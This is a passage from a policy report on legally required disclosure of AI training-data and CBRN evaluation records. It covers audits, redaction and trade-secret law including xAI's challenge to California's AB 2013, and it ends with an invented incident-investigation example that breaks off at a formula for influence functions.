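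A disclosure law could still require commitments, random seeds and regular checkpoints now, so that investigators could apply better methods later. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies would take 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a company with a frontier data centre. But regulators should not treat a successful check as proof that the manifest is complete.

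### Repeating and inspecting evaluations

Evaluations are easier to check than training data because an outsider can rerun the test. Registering a threshold in advance takes less work than rerunning the test because it requires no access to the model, but it doesn't verify the reported score.

| Check | Access needed | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat by a government institute | The model before release, with and without safeguards, plus the developer's methods and results | Wrong scores and weak elicitation | Changes to the model after the test |
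| Repeat by a private evaluator | The same, usually under a contract with the developer | The same, and sometimes gaps in the official tests | Anything the contract puts out of scope |
| Inspection of transcripts | Complete logs of every run, with prompts, settings and grading | Broken tools, miscounted refusals and discarded runs | Abilities that nobody tried to bring out |
| Advance registration | A dated plan, but no access to the model | Moved thresholds and selective reporting | False results |

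*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. They can repeat a benchmark this way if the developer also supplies a version without safeguards and lets them switch off any filters.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Fine-tuning better shows the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, and the probabilities let evaluators reach a firm result with fewer runs. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the model's internal calculations. It allows the most accurate tests but carries the greatest security risk. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access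 on a closed commercial model. The researchers consider grey-box access achievable now, and it seems the right standard for a model close to a CBRN threshold.

Evaluators also need enough time. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, they can run existing tests but usually cannot design a new one or repeat one that failed. If testing takes longer, however, the developer may change the model significantly before release. Developers should therefore record hashes of both the weights the evaluators tested and the weights they release, and explain any difference.

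Repeating a test may not settle a disagreement. Suppose a developer reports a score of 45% on 100 questions and an institute gets 57% on another 100 of the same kind. The 12-point gap could be due to chance, which can produce differences of up to about 14 points at the usual 95% level. With 400 questions each, that margin would fall to about seven points, and the same gap would be good evidence of a real difference. The regulator would still have to find out whether the cause was dishonesty, better prompts or a different version of the model.

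A government institute can use classified questions in CBRN tests, and it does not depend on the developer for income. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American government institutes examine several versions of their safeguards. A private evaluator may have more specialised staff, but it relies on the developer for access and perhaps for payment. Neither has to repeat every test. If a developer has manipulated one of its ten tests and an institute picks three of the ten at random to repeat, there is a 30% chance that the institute will pick the manipulated one.

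Reading transcripts is cheaper than running the tests again and often explains a surprising score. A reviewer can see whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or lost points because a software tool crashed. The reviewer needs the log of every run, since a developer could otherwise hand over only the favourable ones. Developers could commit to these logs with hashes, as they would for a data manifest. Current practice can fall well short. OpenAI once gave METR, the model-testing organisation, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement gives an evaluator useful context but still requires trusting the developer.

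Advance registration would address the problem in the ten-run example if the plan fixed the number of runs and required the developer to report the average. The plan should also name the test version, the tools, the time limits and the score that would trigger a response. The FRONTIER Act's nearest equivalent is its requirement to publish risk thresholds in a framework. But under the July 2026 text, a developer could change its framework significantly and publish the justification up to 30 days later, possibly after releasing the model. Drafters should require developers to register any change before they see the results it would affect.

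### Audits, false statements and whistleblowers

Technical checks need legal support, because a developer can otherwise refuse access or ignore the auditor's findings. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. As written, section 9 of the bill would probably have blocked the Illinois audits.

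Auditors and verifiers would be entitled to see unredacted records and to question staff. A verifier would also have to report any significant limit on its access, so officials would learn if a developer had withheld the training data. However, the annual audit measures compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. If that framework contains no commitments on data filtering, the auditor has no clear reason to examine the manifest. A disclosure law should require the audit to cover both the data records and the evaluation records, with a minimum sample of each.

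Bans on false statements can also leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers the public report on each model, but only the subjects that the report must include. Training data is not one of them, so a developer that volunteered a false account of its filtering might not break this rule. The ban also doesn't cover the confidential summaries on internal use. It requires proof that the developer knew a statement was false, which is difficult to establish when the person who signed the report did not handle the data. A law could require a named executive to certify both the training-data and CBRN evaluation records after reasonable enquiries, and to correct any error within a fixed period. Developers could then correct honest mistakes safely, and a failure to correct one would be easier to punish.

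Whistleblowers could reveal an omitted dataset, but they need legal protection. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may leave out an engineer who only prepares data. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but a false manifest does not count as one. The text also contains no protection against retaliation. A disclosure law should protect anyone who works on the records, including contractors and employees of data suppliers.

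### Whether auditors would be independent and numerous enough

OpenAI supports part of this approach. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (15 September 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessments at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. The company had not previously backed a federal mandate of this kind. The endorsement covered only parts of the bill. The bill does not require training-data records, so the endorsement is not evidence that OpenAI would accept an audit of them.

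The main doubt about independence is that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The July text bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor that hopes to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Perhaps few organisations would accept the work without some immunity, but immunity would leave the threat of losing their licence as verifiers' main reason to be careful.

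People also move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves do not show that anyone's advice was biased. But a ban on financial interests would not cover an auditor who hoped to work for the developer next year, so a law might need to make auditors wait before taking such jobs.

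Capacity may be the more immediate problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently had similar concerns, because the July text would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and would never begin if no organisation qualified.

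Few people are qualified to audit CBRN records, and the White House's end-of-year deadline for hiring safety auditors is already adding to demand. A regulator could make better use of these people by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee. Auditors would then have less reason to please the company they audit, and the regulator could assign the few biology specialists to the models closest to a dangerous threshold.

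## How to protect trade secrets and hazardous information

Auditors and regulators need to see records that developers have good reasons to hide from other people. Suppose a data manifest lists four virology datasets. The first came from a supplier that competitors have not discovered. The second is small but greatly improved the model's score on a dangerous-capability test. A government laboratory supplied the third under a security agreement. The fourth contains journal articles that the developer copied without permission. The developer might redact all four names as "confidential," but it would have a different reason for each, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

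### Four reasons for secrecy

A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it. An official can read a data supplier's name without harming the developer, as long as the official keeps it confidential. Trade secrets also lose value as methods change, so a law could allow publication after a few years.

Hazardous information is harder to manage than trade secrets because anyone might misuse it, so each additional reader adds some risk, even inside the government. It also stays sensitive longer, since a fact that helps someone make a weapon does not become harmless when the developer releases its next model. The best protection is to limit the material to a few specialists and, where possible, have them read it where it is already stored.

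Governments decide who may read classified information, and a developer cannot waive their rules. Some unclassified material is also security-sensitive, such as a description of how a company protects its model weights from theft. Handling either kind requires secure premises and cleared staff, which an ordinary regulator may not have.

The fourth reason is exposure to lawsuits. Authors might use a data record to prove that a developer copied their work, and other people might learn from it that the developer had collected their personal information. This gives developers a motive to write vague records, but it does not justify keeping the facts from a safety regulator. A law could forbid the regulator to pass a filing to plaintiffs. Plaintiffs could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over the same facts, and courts have issued protective orders that keep such material confidential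 during a case. An official who noticed probable copyright infringement could not report it, but that seems acceptable in exchange for candid records about weapons risk, provided the rule protects only the filing and gives the developer no immunity.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, the main court case on disclosing training data, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). AB 2013, the state's law on training-data summaries, took effect three days later.

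In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the lawsuit continued. Its first claim relies on the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets because they are valuable when competitors do not know them and the company restricts them to employees who need them for a particular project. A rival that learned them could see what its own training data lacked.

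xAI made the takings claim in two forms. It argued that publishing a trade secret destroys the owner's right to exclude others, which amounts to seizing the property outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory.

Under the more conventional form of the claim, a court weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI said it had begun investing in its datasets in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced the bill. The law also covers systems released as far back as January 2022 and gives developers no way to mark information as confidential. In xAI's view, consumers judge a model by how well it works, so disclosure would mainly benefit its rivals.

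Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much of value. A company could disclose that it filters its data without explaining a new filtering method. He also thinks the information is more useful to the public than xAI acknowledges, partly because it can help outsiders judge whether a model saw test questions during training. xAI weakened its own argument by posting a limited disclosure and telling the court that it revealed no trade secrets, though the company worried that California might demand more.

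xAI argued that AB 2013 violates its free-speech rights by forcing it to speak about a subject the state chose. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague because it does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary must be.

### Why the judge refused, and what remains open

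Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that dataset details could hypothetically be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but he faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading". To win on this point, a developer will probably have to show the court, in confidence, a specific secret that the law would force it to publish.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models, and the Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical or scientific data. He applied an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly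 advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. A more lenient test exists for purely factual disclosures, but he noted that the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He also thought the list of required topics made up for the vagueness of the phrase "high-level summary".

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not uphold the law. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but did not find it likely. He left open whether any particular fact about xAI's data is a trade secret. Later evidence could also show that summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to.

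xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. The district judge has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

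The appeal judges' reasoning will matter for weapons-risk disclosures too. Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted xAI's free-speech arguments, this would also call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. On the other side, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. It argues that Ninth Circuit precedent already treats some legally required disclosures as commercial speech, even though they advertise nothing.

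If developers had to disclose information confidentially to a safety regulator, the government couldn't defend that duty by citing the benefit to consumers, as Judge Bernal did, because consumers would never see the filing. It would have to cite public safety, a weightier interest than helping shoppers compare products. Drafters should therefore write the safety purpose into the law. AB 2013 doesn't state its purpose, so xAI and California have been arguing about what it is for.

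### What the pesticide case allows

The leading precedent on giving trade secrets to a regulator is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, objected to a law that let the agency publish much of it and use it to assess competitors' products.

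The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what protection was guaranteed by law when the company submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of safety data | No |
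| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited secrecy, with use and publication allowed on stated terms | No |

The last row strongly supports a confidential disclosure duty. A company that knows the terms of disclosure in advance cannot reasonably expect more secrecy than those terms offer, as long as the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A duty to file training-data records and CBRN results in confidence would also burden companies less than the pesticide law did, because the regulator would not publish the sensitive parts.

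If a law guarantees that all records will stay secret forever, and officials later need to publish a warning based on one, the government may owe the developer compensation. The law should therefore include exceptions from the start. These could allow the regulator to publish when there is a serious risk to the public, to share records with named agencies, and to use one developer's records when it assesses another's model. The last exception is easy to overlook, but in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto the Supreme Court treated the EPA's use of Monsanto's data to assess rivals' products as a possible taking of property, even without public disclosure.

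AI developers could argue that their position differs from Monsanto's. Monsanto submitted data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell its products, whereas most AI laws require disclosure without granting a licence. California can reply that developers get access to its market in return, but Hattingh notes that this argument is weaker for models already released, since their developers can no longer refuse the exchange. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's would be closer to the pesticide law. For models already released, the safer course is to collect the records in confidence and publish little from them.

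xAI also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which another federal appeals court ruled in 2002 for tobacco companies that objected to disclosing their ingredients in Massachusetts. That precedent does not bind the Ninth Circuit, but it makes the comparison with ingredient labels less comfortable for California. It is less of a threat to a confidential duty, because the companies' main fear was that competitors would learn their recipes.

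Remedies also differ between federal and state disclosure laws. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government, so the lower court should not have blocked the pesticide law. Companies cannot use the same process to claim compensation from a state, and xAI complains that AB 2013 itself provides none. Congress would therefore be in a stronger position than a state legislature to require sensitive disclosures.

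### Which details could help a wrongdoer

Most of a CBRN evaluation record would be of little use to someone planning an attack. The number of questions, the score, the statistical methods and the qualifications of the human comparison group describe how well the model did without revealing how to do the task. The public needs these facts most, so developers should rarely be able to withhold them.

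Other parts of the records could save an attacker time or money:

- A list of sensitive datasets, especially one that ranked them by how much they improved a model's performance, would tell an attacker what to use for fine-tuning, which can cheaply restore an ability that filtering removed.
- An account of failed safeguards could explain how to get round them. The risk is greatest while the weakness still exists, and it may persist in other companies' models after one developer has fixed it.
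- Test questions and answers can identify the difficult steps in a dangerous process and explain how to overcome them. Publishing them also spoils the test for later models.

Publishing the search terms in a data filter carries a similar risk. They list the subjects that specialists consider most dangerous, and someone could use them to find the material the filter is meant to remove.

Context can also make a harmless item hazardous. A single score for "biology" reveals almost nothing useful, but separate scores for each stage of making a named agent would show where a model could help most. McCaslin and colleagues describe "attention hazards" alongside information hazards. Information that is already public can become more dangerous when an official document draws attention to it.

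Some information about sensitive subjects can still be made public. Published research already names many of the relevant datasets, and the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels openly describe categories of sensitive data. The public could learn that a model was trained on three level 3 datasets without learning which ones or how much each contributed.

### When a redaction gives something away

Redactions can reveal information. If a developer publishes results for five biology tests and removes the sixth, readers will suspect that the sixth was alarming, and they may learn from its heading what it measured. They could draw a similar conclusion if a chemistry score appears in every report for two years and then disappears.

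The simplest solution is to withhold the same fields every time, whatever the results, so that readers cannot infer anything about a particular model from an empty field. A standard form could list the topic of each test in broad terms, while the step-by-step scores would always go to cleared readers. Developers should not be able to withhold more fields when the results look bad.

Explanations of redactions need the same care. "Removed to protect public safety" is safe to publish but difficult to check. "Removed because it names the virus family that our filter missed" is useful to an official, but it should not be made public. The public version should give a standard category, and the regulator's copy should give the full reason.

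### Publishing an independent statement instead

In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer withholding a detail from the public share it with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's attestation instead. Readers then don't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

How much this helps depends on what the statement covers. Suppose a developer withholds the questions from a virology benchmark. A weak attestation would be that an institute "reviewed the evaluation and found it appropriate". A useful one might read:

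*Three virologists read all 400 questions and 50 randomly chosen transcripts on 12 November. The questions test laboratory troubleshooting at the level the developer describes. The answer key was wrong in four cases, which changes the reported score by less than one percentage point. The reviewers did not check whether the model had seen the questions in training.*

That text contains no hazardous information, but readers learn from it who did the review, how much the reviewers saw, what they concluded and what they did not check. A full attestation should also identify the model version and any financial ties between the reviewers and the developer.

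Under STREAM, the independent body's statement appears in the developer's own report. A developer under a voluntary standard could leave out an unfavourable statement, so a law should let the independent body publish its statement directly or require the developer to print it unchanged.

McCaslin and colleagues also let a developer use attestations whenever it reasonably believes that publishing a detail would be against the public interest, even where the standard does not mention a hazard. This flexibility makes sense in a voluntary standard because nobody can predict every hazard. In a law, it would give developers too much discretion unless the law also listed facts that must always be public.

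### Redaction rules in three laws

SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state must leave trade secrets out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve that makes a takings claim less likely but somewhat reduces transparency. Developers may also redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the removed information for five years.

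According to Hattingh, the RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets. He expects both laws to survive a takings challenge more easily than AB 2013 because they deal with catastrophic risks, where the public interest is more obvious than in a list of data sources. He adds that the exemptions create new problems.

If a law does not define trade secrets, companies can use the protection to keep safety data from the public, as happened in US pesticide regulation. In 1972 Congress let pesticide companies mark data as trade secrets but did not define the term. The EPA thought it covered mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts ruled that it could include health and safety data, which stopped the agency from releasing much of the evidence behind its decisions. In 1978 Congress made health and safety data available despite the trade-secret rules, but continued to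 protect manufacturing processes in most circumstances.

An AI law could make a similar distinction. Developers would have to publish test scores, sample sizes, model versions and the overall performance of their filters, and could not withhold these as trade secrets. They could still keep secret the exact mixture of training data and the design of their filters.

Like SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to give a reason for each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. It would also require them to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This is a considerable improvement, because an official could compare the two versions and see whether the developer had hidden a real secret or an embarrassing result.

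Section 4, which covers the developer's own reports, allows redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". Read broadly, that phrase could cover how often a safeguard fails. Section 5, on independent assessments, is stricter, permitting redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary". It also lets federal officials and participating state attorneys general challenge a redaction that seems too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified, but section 5 does not specify what happens if it was unjustified. A drafter should apply the stricter standard and the right of challenge to both sections, and set a deadline for publishing anything wrongly removed.

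The bill is also inconsistent about the annual compliance audit. One provision would require the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, but the general rule on redactions would require an unredacted copy.

Five years may be too short a time to keep the record, because people can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely. The bill has a better rule for audit reports, which a developer must keep while it deploys any frontier model and for five years afterwards. For open-weight models, the regulator or a public archive should eventually take over the record, since the developer might close.

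If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the bill would let it delay the public report until it deploys the model more widely. The developer would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins. The exception suits a model built for a defence agency, but officials would need to check that companies did not use it for ordinary customers.

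### Public-records requests

Confidential filings can become public if someone requests them from the government. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It has no general exemption for scientific information that is merely dangerous. A company's list of working safeguard bypasses might qualify as commercial information, but a university's might not.

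Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports, summaries and supporting material from FOIA. Section 4 has no such exemption, although it would generate the unredacted reports and the summaries of internal risks. The wording in section 5 may also be inadequate, because FOIA has required new laws that create such exemptions to cite paragraph (b)(3) since 2009, and the July text cites only the FOIA section as a whole.

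State attorneys general who opted in would receive some of the same reports, and each state has its own public-records law. SB 53 exempts the confidential reports that California's Office of Emergency Services receives from the state's public-records law, but other states might have no equivalent exemption. Congress could require states to promise confidentiality before they receive any reports, or allow their staff to read the most sensitive material but not take copies.

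An exemption from public disclosure should cover only the sensitive parts of a file. A broader one would also hide the regulator's own failures, such as a warning that its staff never read. The law could require officials to release the rest on request and publish yearly totals of reports received, redactions challenged and inspections completed.

### Securing the regulator's own store

A regulator that collected unredacted records from every frontier developer would hold a more complete record of weaknesses than any one company does. Spies and criminals would have reason to attack it, and governments do lose sensitive files. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records from background checks on about 21.5 million people.

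The best protection is for regulators to collect less information. A regulator needs to know that a set of test questions exists and has not been changed. It can establish this with a cryptographic hash while the questions stay with the developer or an AI security institute, where specialists could read them on site. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require auditors to read material on site and restrict copying and note-taking. But the same bill would send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of developers' public reports, including any hazardous passages. Exempting hazardous material would be safer, provided the regulator could inspect it at any time and the developer could not delete it.

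The regulator should keep the information it collects in separate systems, so that someone who broke into the commercial files could not reach the hazardous ones. Under section 4, only staff with a specific need could read incident reports and reports on catastrophic risk. That restriction should also cover the unredacted copies, which it currently does not. A reasonable minimum would be the precautions xAI described to the court for its datasets, including time-limited access, security alerts and breach drills.

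The pesticide law makes it a crime for an official or contractor to wrongfully disclose trade secrets. An AI law could copy that penalty and extend it to hazardous information, with an exception for employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. It should also require the regulator to tell affected developers promptly about a breach, since they may need to replace a safeguard if the breach exposed how it works.

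### Sharing between governments

Frontier developers release the same models in many countries, so regulators could learn from one another's findings. If the EU's AI Office discovered that a filter had failed, American officials would want to know before the developer used it again. But each time regulators share information across borders, they put it under another country's laws and create another copy that could be stolen.

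Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act allow sharing with US states but not with foreign regulators. Given the Monsanto case, American drafters should authorise any sharing with foreign regulators before developers submit their records.

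Governments could usually begin by sharing only their conclusions with each other. A British institute might confirm that it had tested a particular model version and found a serious weakness in its biology safeguards, without sending the prompts that exposed it. The recipient could request more if it had suitable staff and storage, and would need the sender's permission to pass anything on. The law should also keep commercial details away from competitors, including state-owned ones. The pesticide law similarly bars the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original submitter's consent.

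### Twelve items and who should read them

The table applies these distinctions to the two records. "Regulator" means officials with a specific need to see the item, and "cleared readers" means government and outside specialists with security clearance. If an item has both commercial value and hazardous content, the stricter limit applies.

| Item | Who reads it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date of each test | Public | Readers need to know which product a result describes, and these facts give an attacker no technical help |
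| Overall scores, sample sizes, uncertainty and human comparison | Public | Outsiders can judge the result without learning how to do the task |
| Scores for each step of making a named agent | Cleared readers | They show where the model would help an attacker most |
| Test questions, answers and full transcripts | Cleared readers | They may contain hazardous instructions, and publication would spoil the test |
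| Whether and when the developer filtered CBRN data, with overall recall | Public | A claim of filtering means little without recall, and one overall figure reveals little about the method |
| Filter search terms, and recall for each subject and language | Cleared readers | Together they point to dangerous material and to what the filter missed |
| Suppliers and names of licensed datasets without sensitive content | Regulator | Competitors could approach the same suppliers |
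| Exact data mixture and cleaning methods | Regulator | They may be valuable trade secrets, but officials need them to check the filtering |
| Names of datasets at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels, and their effect on scores | Cleared readers | A ranked list would help someone choose fine-tuning data. The public sees only the number at each level |
| Safeguard bypasses that still work | Cleared readers | Anyone could use them. The public sees how often the safeguards block dangerous requests |
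| Licence disputes and doubts about copyright or personal data | Regulator | They help officials trace a dataset, and a limit on passing them to litigants encourages candour |
| Results of nuclear tests that use classified questions | Cleared government staff | The law restricts access. The public sees the test date, the model version and the agency that holds the result |

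## How investigators would use the records

Training-data and CBRN evaluation records matter most when a model appears to have a dangerous capability that its developer did not expect. Investigators need to find out whether the capability is real, what produced it and which other models might share it. There seems to be no published investigation of this kind for a CBRN capability, so a procedure has to draw on reporting laws, laboratory experiments and practice in other industries.

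### What would open an investigation

An investigation might start with a misuse case, like those Anthropic described in September 2026. Investigators would then need the user's conversations as well as the model's records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that companies may be unable to monitor some of the material users supply. Keeping user data also creates privacy risks, because attackers can sometimes work out identities even after a company has disguised them.

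Outside researchers might report that a small amount of fine-tuning gives an open model a dangerous skill. They can usually give officials a test to repeat, but they cannot explain the result without the developer's records.

A surprising test result gives the earliest warning, since it can come before anyone is harmed, but US law covers such results poorly. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad federal duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk assessments when they release a model, but not to alert anyone on the day they get a worrying score.

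The fourth starting point is a formal incident report. Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. The last two rows of the table come from the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
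| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
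| FRONTIER Act, July text | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to law enforcement |

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so the developer could not wait for certainty before reporting.

The EU Code requires the most follow-up reporting. Signatories must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, and a developer could hardly do that for a CBRN capability without knowing what it had trained the model on.

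A high score on a biology test would not count as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act. But for the very largest developers, the July text would give a licensed verifier seven days to report new information or an emerging capability that invalidated its earlier finding. A simpler rule would require every covered developer to report within seven days when a CBRN evaluation crosses a threshold the developer has registered, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

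The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model under a provisional order before making a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written factual basis, and the provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. Investigators could test several explanations in that time if the records were complete, but might otherwise spend all of it reconstructing them.

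### The procedure, in order

1. Preserve the records. The developer stops routine deletion and calculates hashes of the models, their checkpoints, the data manifests, the test transcripts and the logs. Data suppliers and cloud companies receive the same instruction.
2. Repeat the original test on the new and old versions with identical settings, then use questions that neither model could have seen.
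3. Compare the versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for every new version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods they used to update it.
4. List the candidate causes, including dull ones such as a change in the test, and write down what result each would predict.
5. Test the candidates, starting with the cheapest experiments.
6. Search other models' manifests for the same dataset, supplier or source of synthetic data, and warn the developers concerned.

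Officials can act before the fifth step. If the second step confirms a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict access to the model while investigators look for the cause.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has registered 50% on a 400-question biology benchmark as its threshold for restricting a model. Version A scored 38%, and version B scores 52%.

The test logs show that testers allowed version A 8,000 tokens per answer and version B 16,000. When investigators give both versions 16,000, version A scores 42% and version B again scores 52%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points between two scores on 400 questions, so the remaining ten points probably reflect a real change in the model.

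The two data manifests show three differences. For version B, the developer added a licensed dataset of laboratory notes (60 million tokens), used 600 million more tokens of synthetic data, and ran three times as much reinforcement learning. The other records narrow the possibilities further:

| Record | What investigators find | What they can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the starting weights | Both versions started from the same pretrained model | New web data, or a weaker pretraining filter |
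| Searchable training data | 12 of the 400 test questions appear in version B's data, and its score without them is 51% | Memorised answers as the main cause |
| Entry for the licensed notes | The developer first used them on 12 May | The notes as the cause of any ability in earlier checkpoints |
| Record of the model that wrote the synthetic data | Its developer never trained it on the licensed notes | Synthetic text as a disguised copy of the notes |
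| List of reinforcement-learning tasks | None concerns biology | Direct practice on biology tasks |

None of these records shows which of the three changes raised the score. To find out, investigators need to test all eight combinations of the changes, including the one with no changes.

Good records greatly reduce the compute this takes. Versions A and B are two of the eight. A third is the checkpoint of version B that the developer saved when it had received as much reinforcement learning as version A. Continuing version A's reinforcement learning produces a fourth. The other four need only two new runs, one with the notes and one with the extra synthetic data, each tested partway through and at the end. If post-training used 5% of version B's training compute, the two new runs would use about 10%, and continuing version A would add to that.

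With 400 questions, a margin of seven points would hide most of the differences, so the investigators use 1,600 new ones, which cuts it to about 3.5 points. The invented results are:

| New data | Reinforcement learning as in version A | Three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% (version A) | 44% |
| Synthetic data | 43% | 45% |
| Licensed notes | 45% | 51% |
| Both | 46% | 52% (version B) |

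The synthetic data make a difference of about one point, which could be chance. The notes and the longer reinforcement learning matter mainly in combination. Most likely, the notes supplied practical knowledge and the longer training taught the model to use it. Investigators should repeat the runs that matter most, because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

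The developer could lower the score to 45% by removing the notes, or to 46% by shortening the reinforcement learning. Removing the notes is probably better, since the longer training presumably improved the model at many harmless tasks.

Investigators can then look for other models trained on the same notes. The developer's manifests show that the developer also used the notes in a version for drug researchers. The supplier's invoices list two other customers, whose models officials can test.

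Without the records, an outsider with access to both versions could confirm that B scored higher but would not know about the licensed notes. They could not identify the supplier's other customers or recreate version B without the notes. They also would not know that the token limits differed, so the change in ability would look larger than it was.

### Influence functions

The two retraining runs were practical because the manifests left only a few suspect datasets. If thousands of datasets had changed, investigators would first have needed to shorten the list. Training-data attribution methods are meant to do this by scoring each training example.

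Influence functions are the best-known method. They estimate what would happen if a developer left out one training example and trained the model again:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms are:

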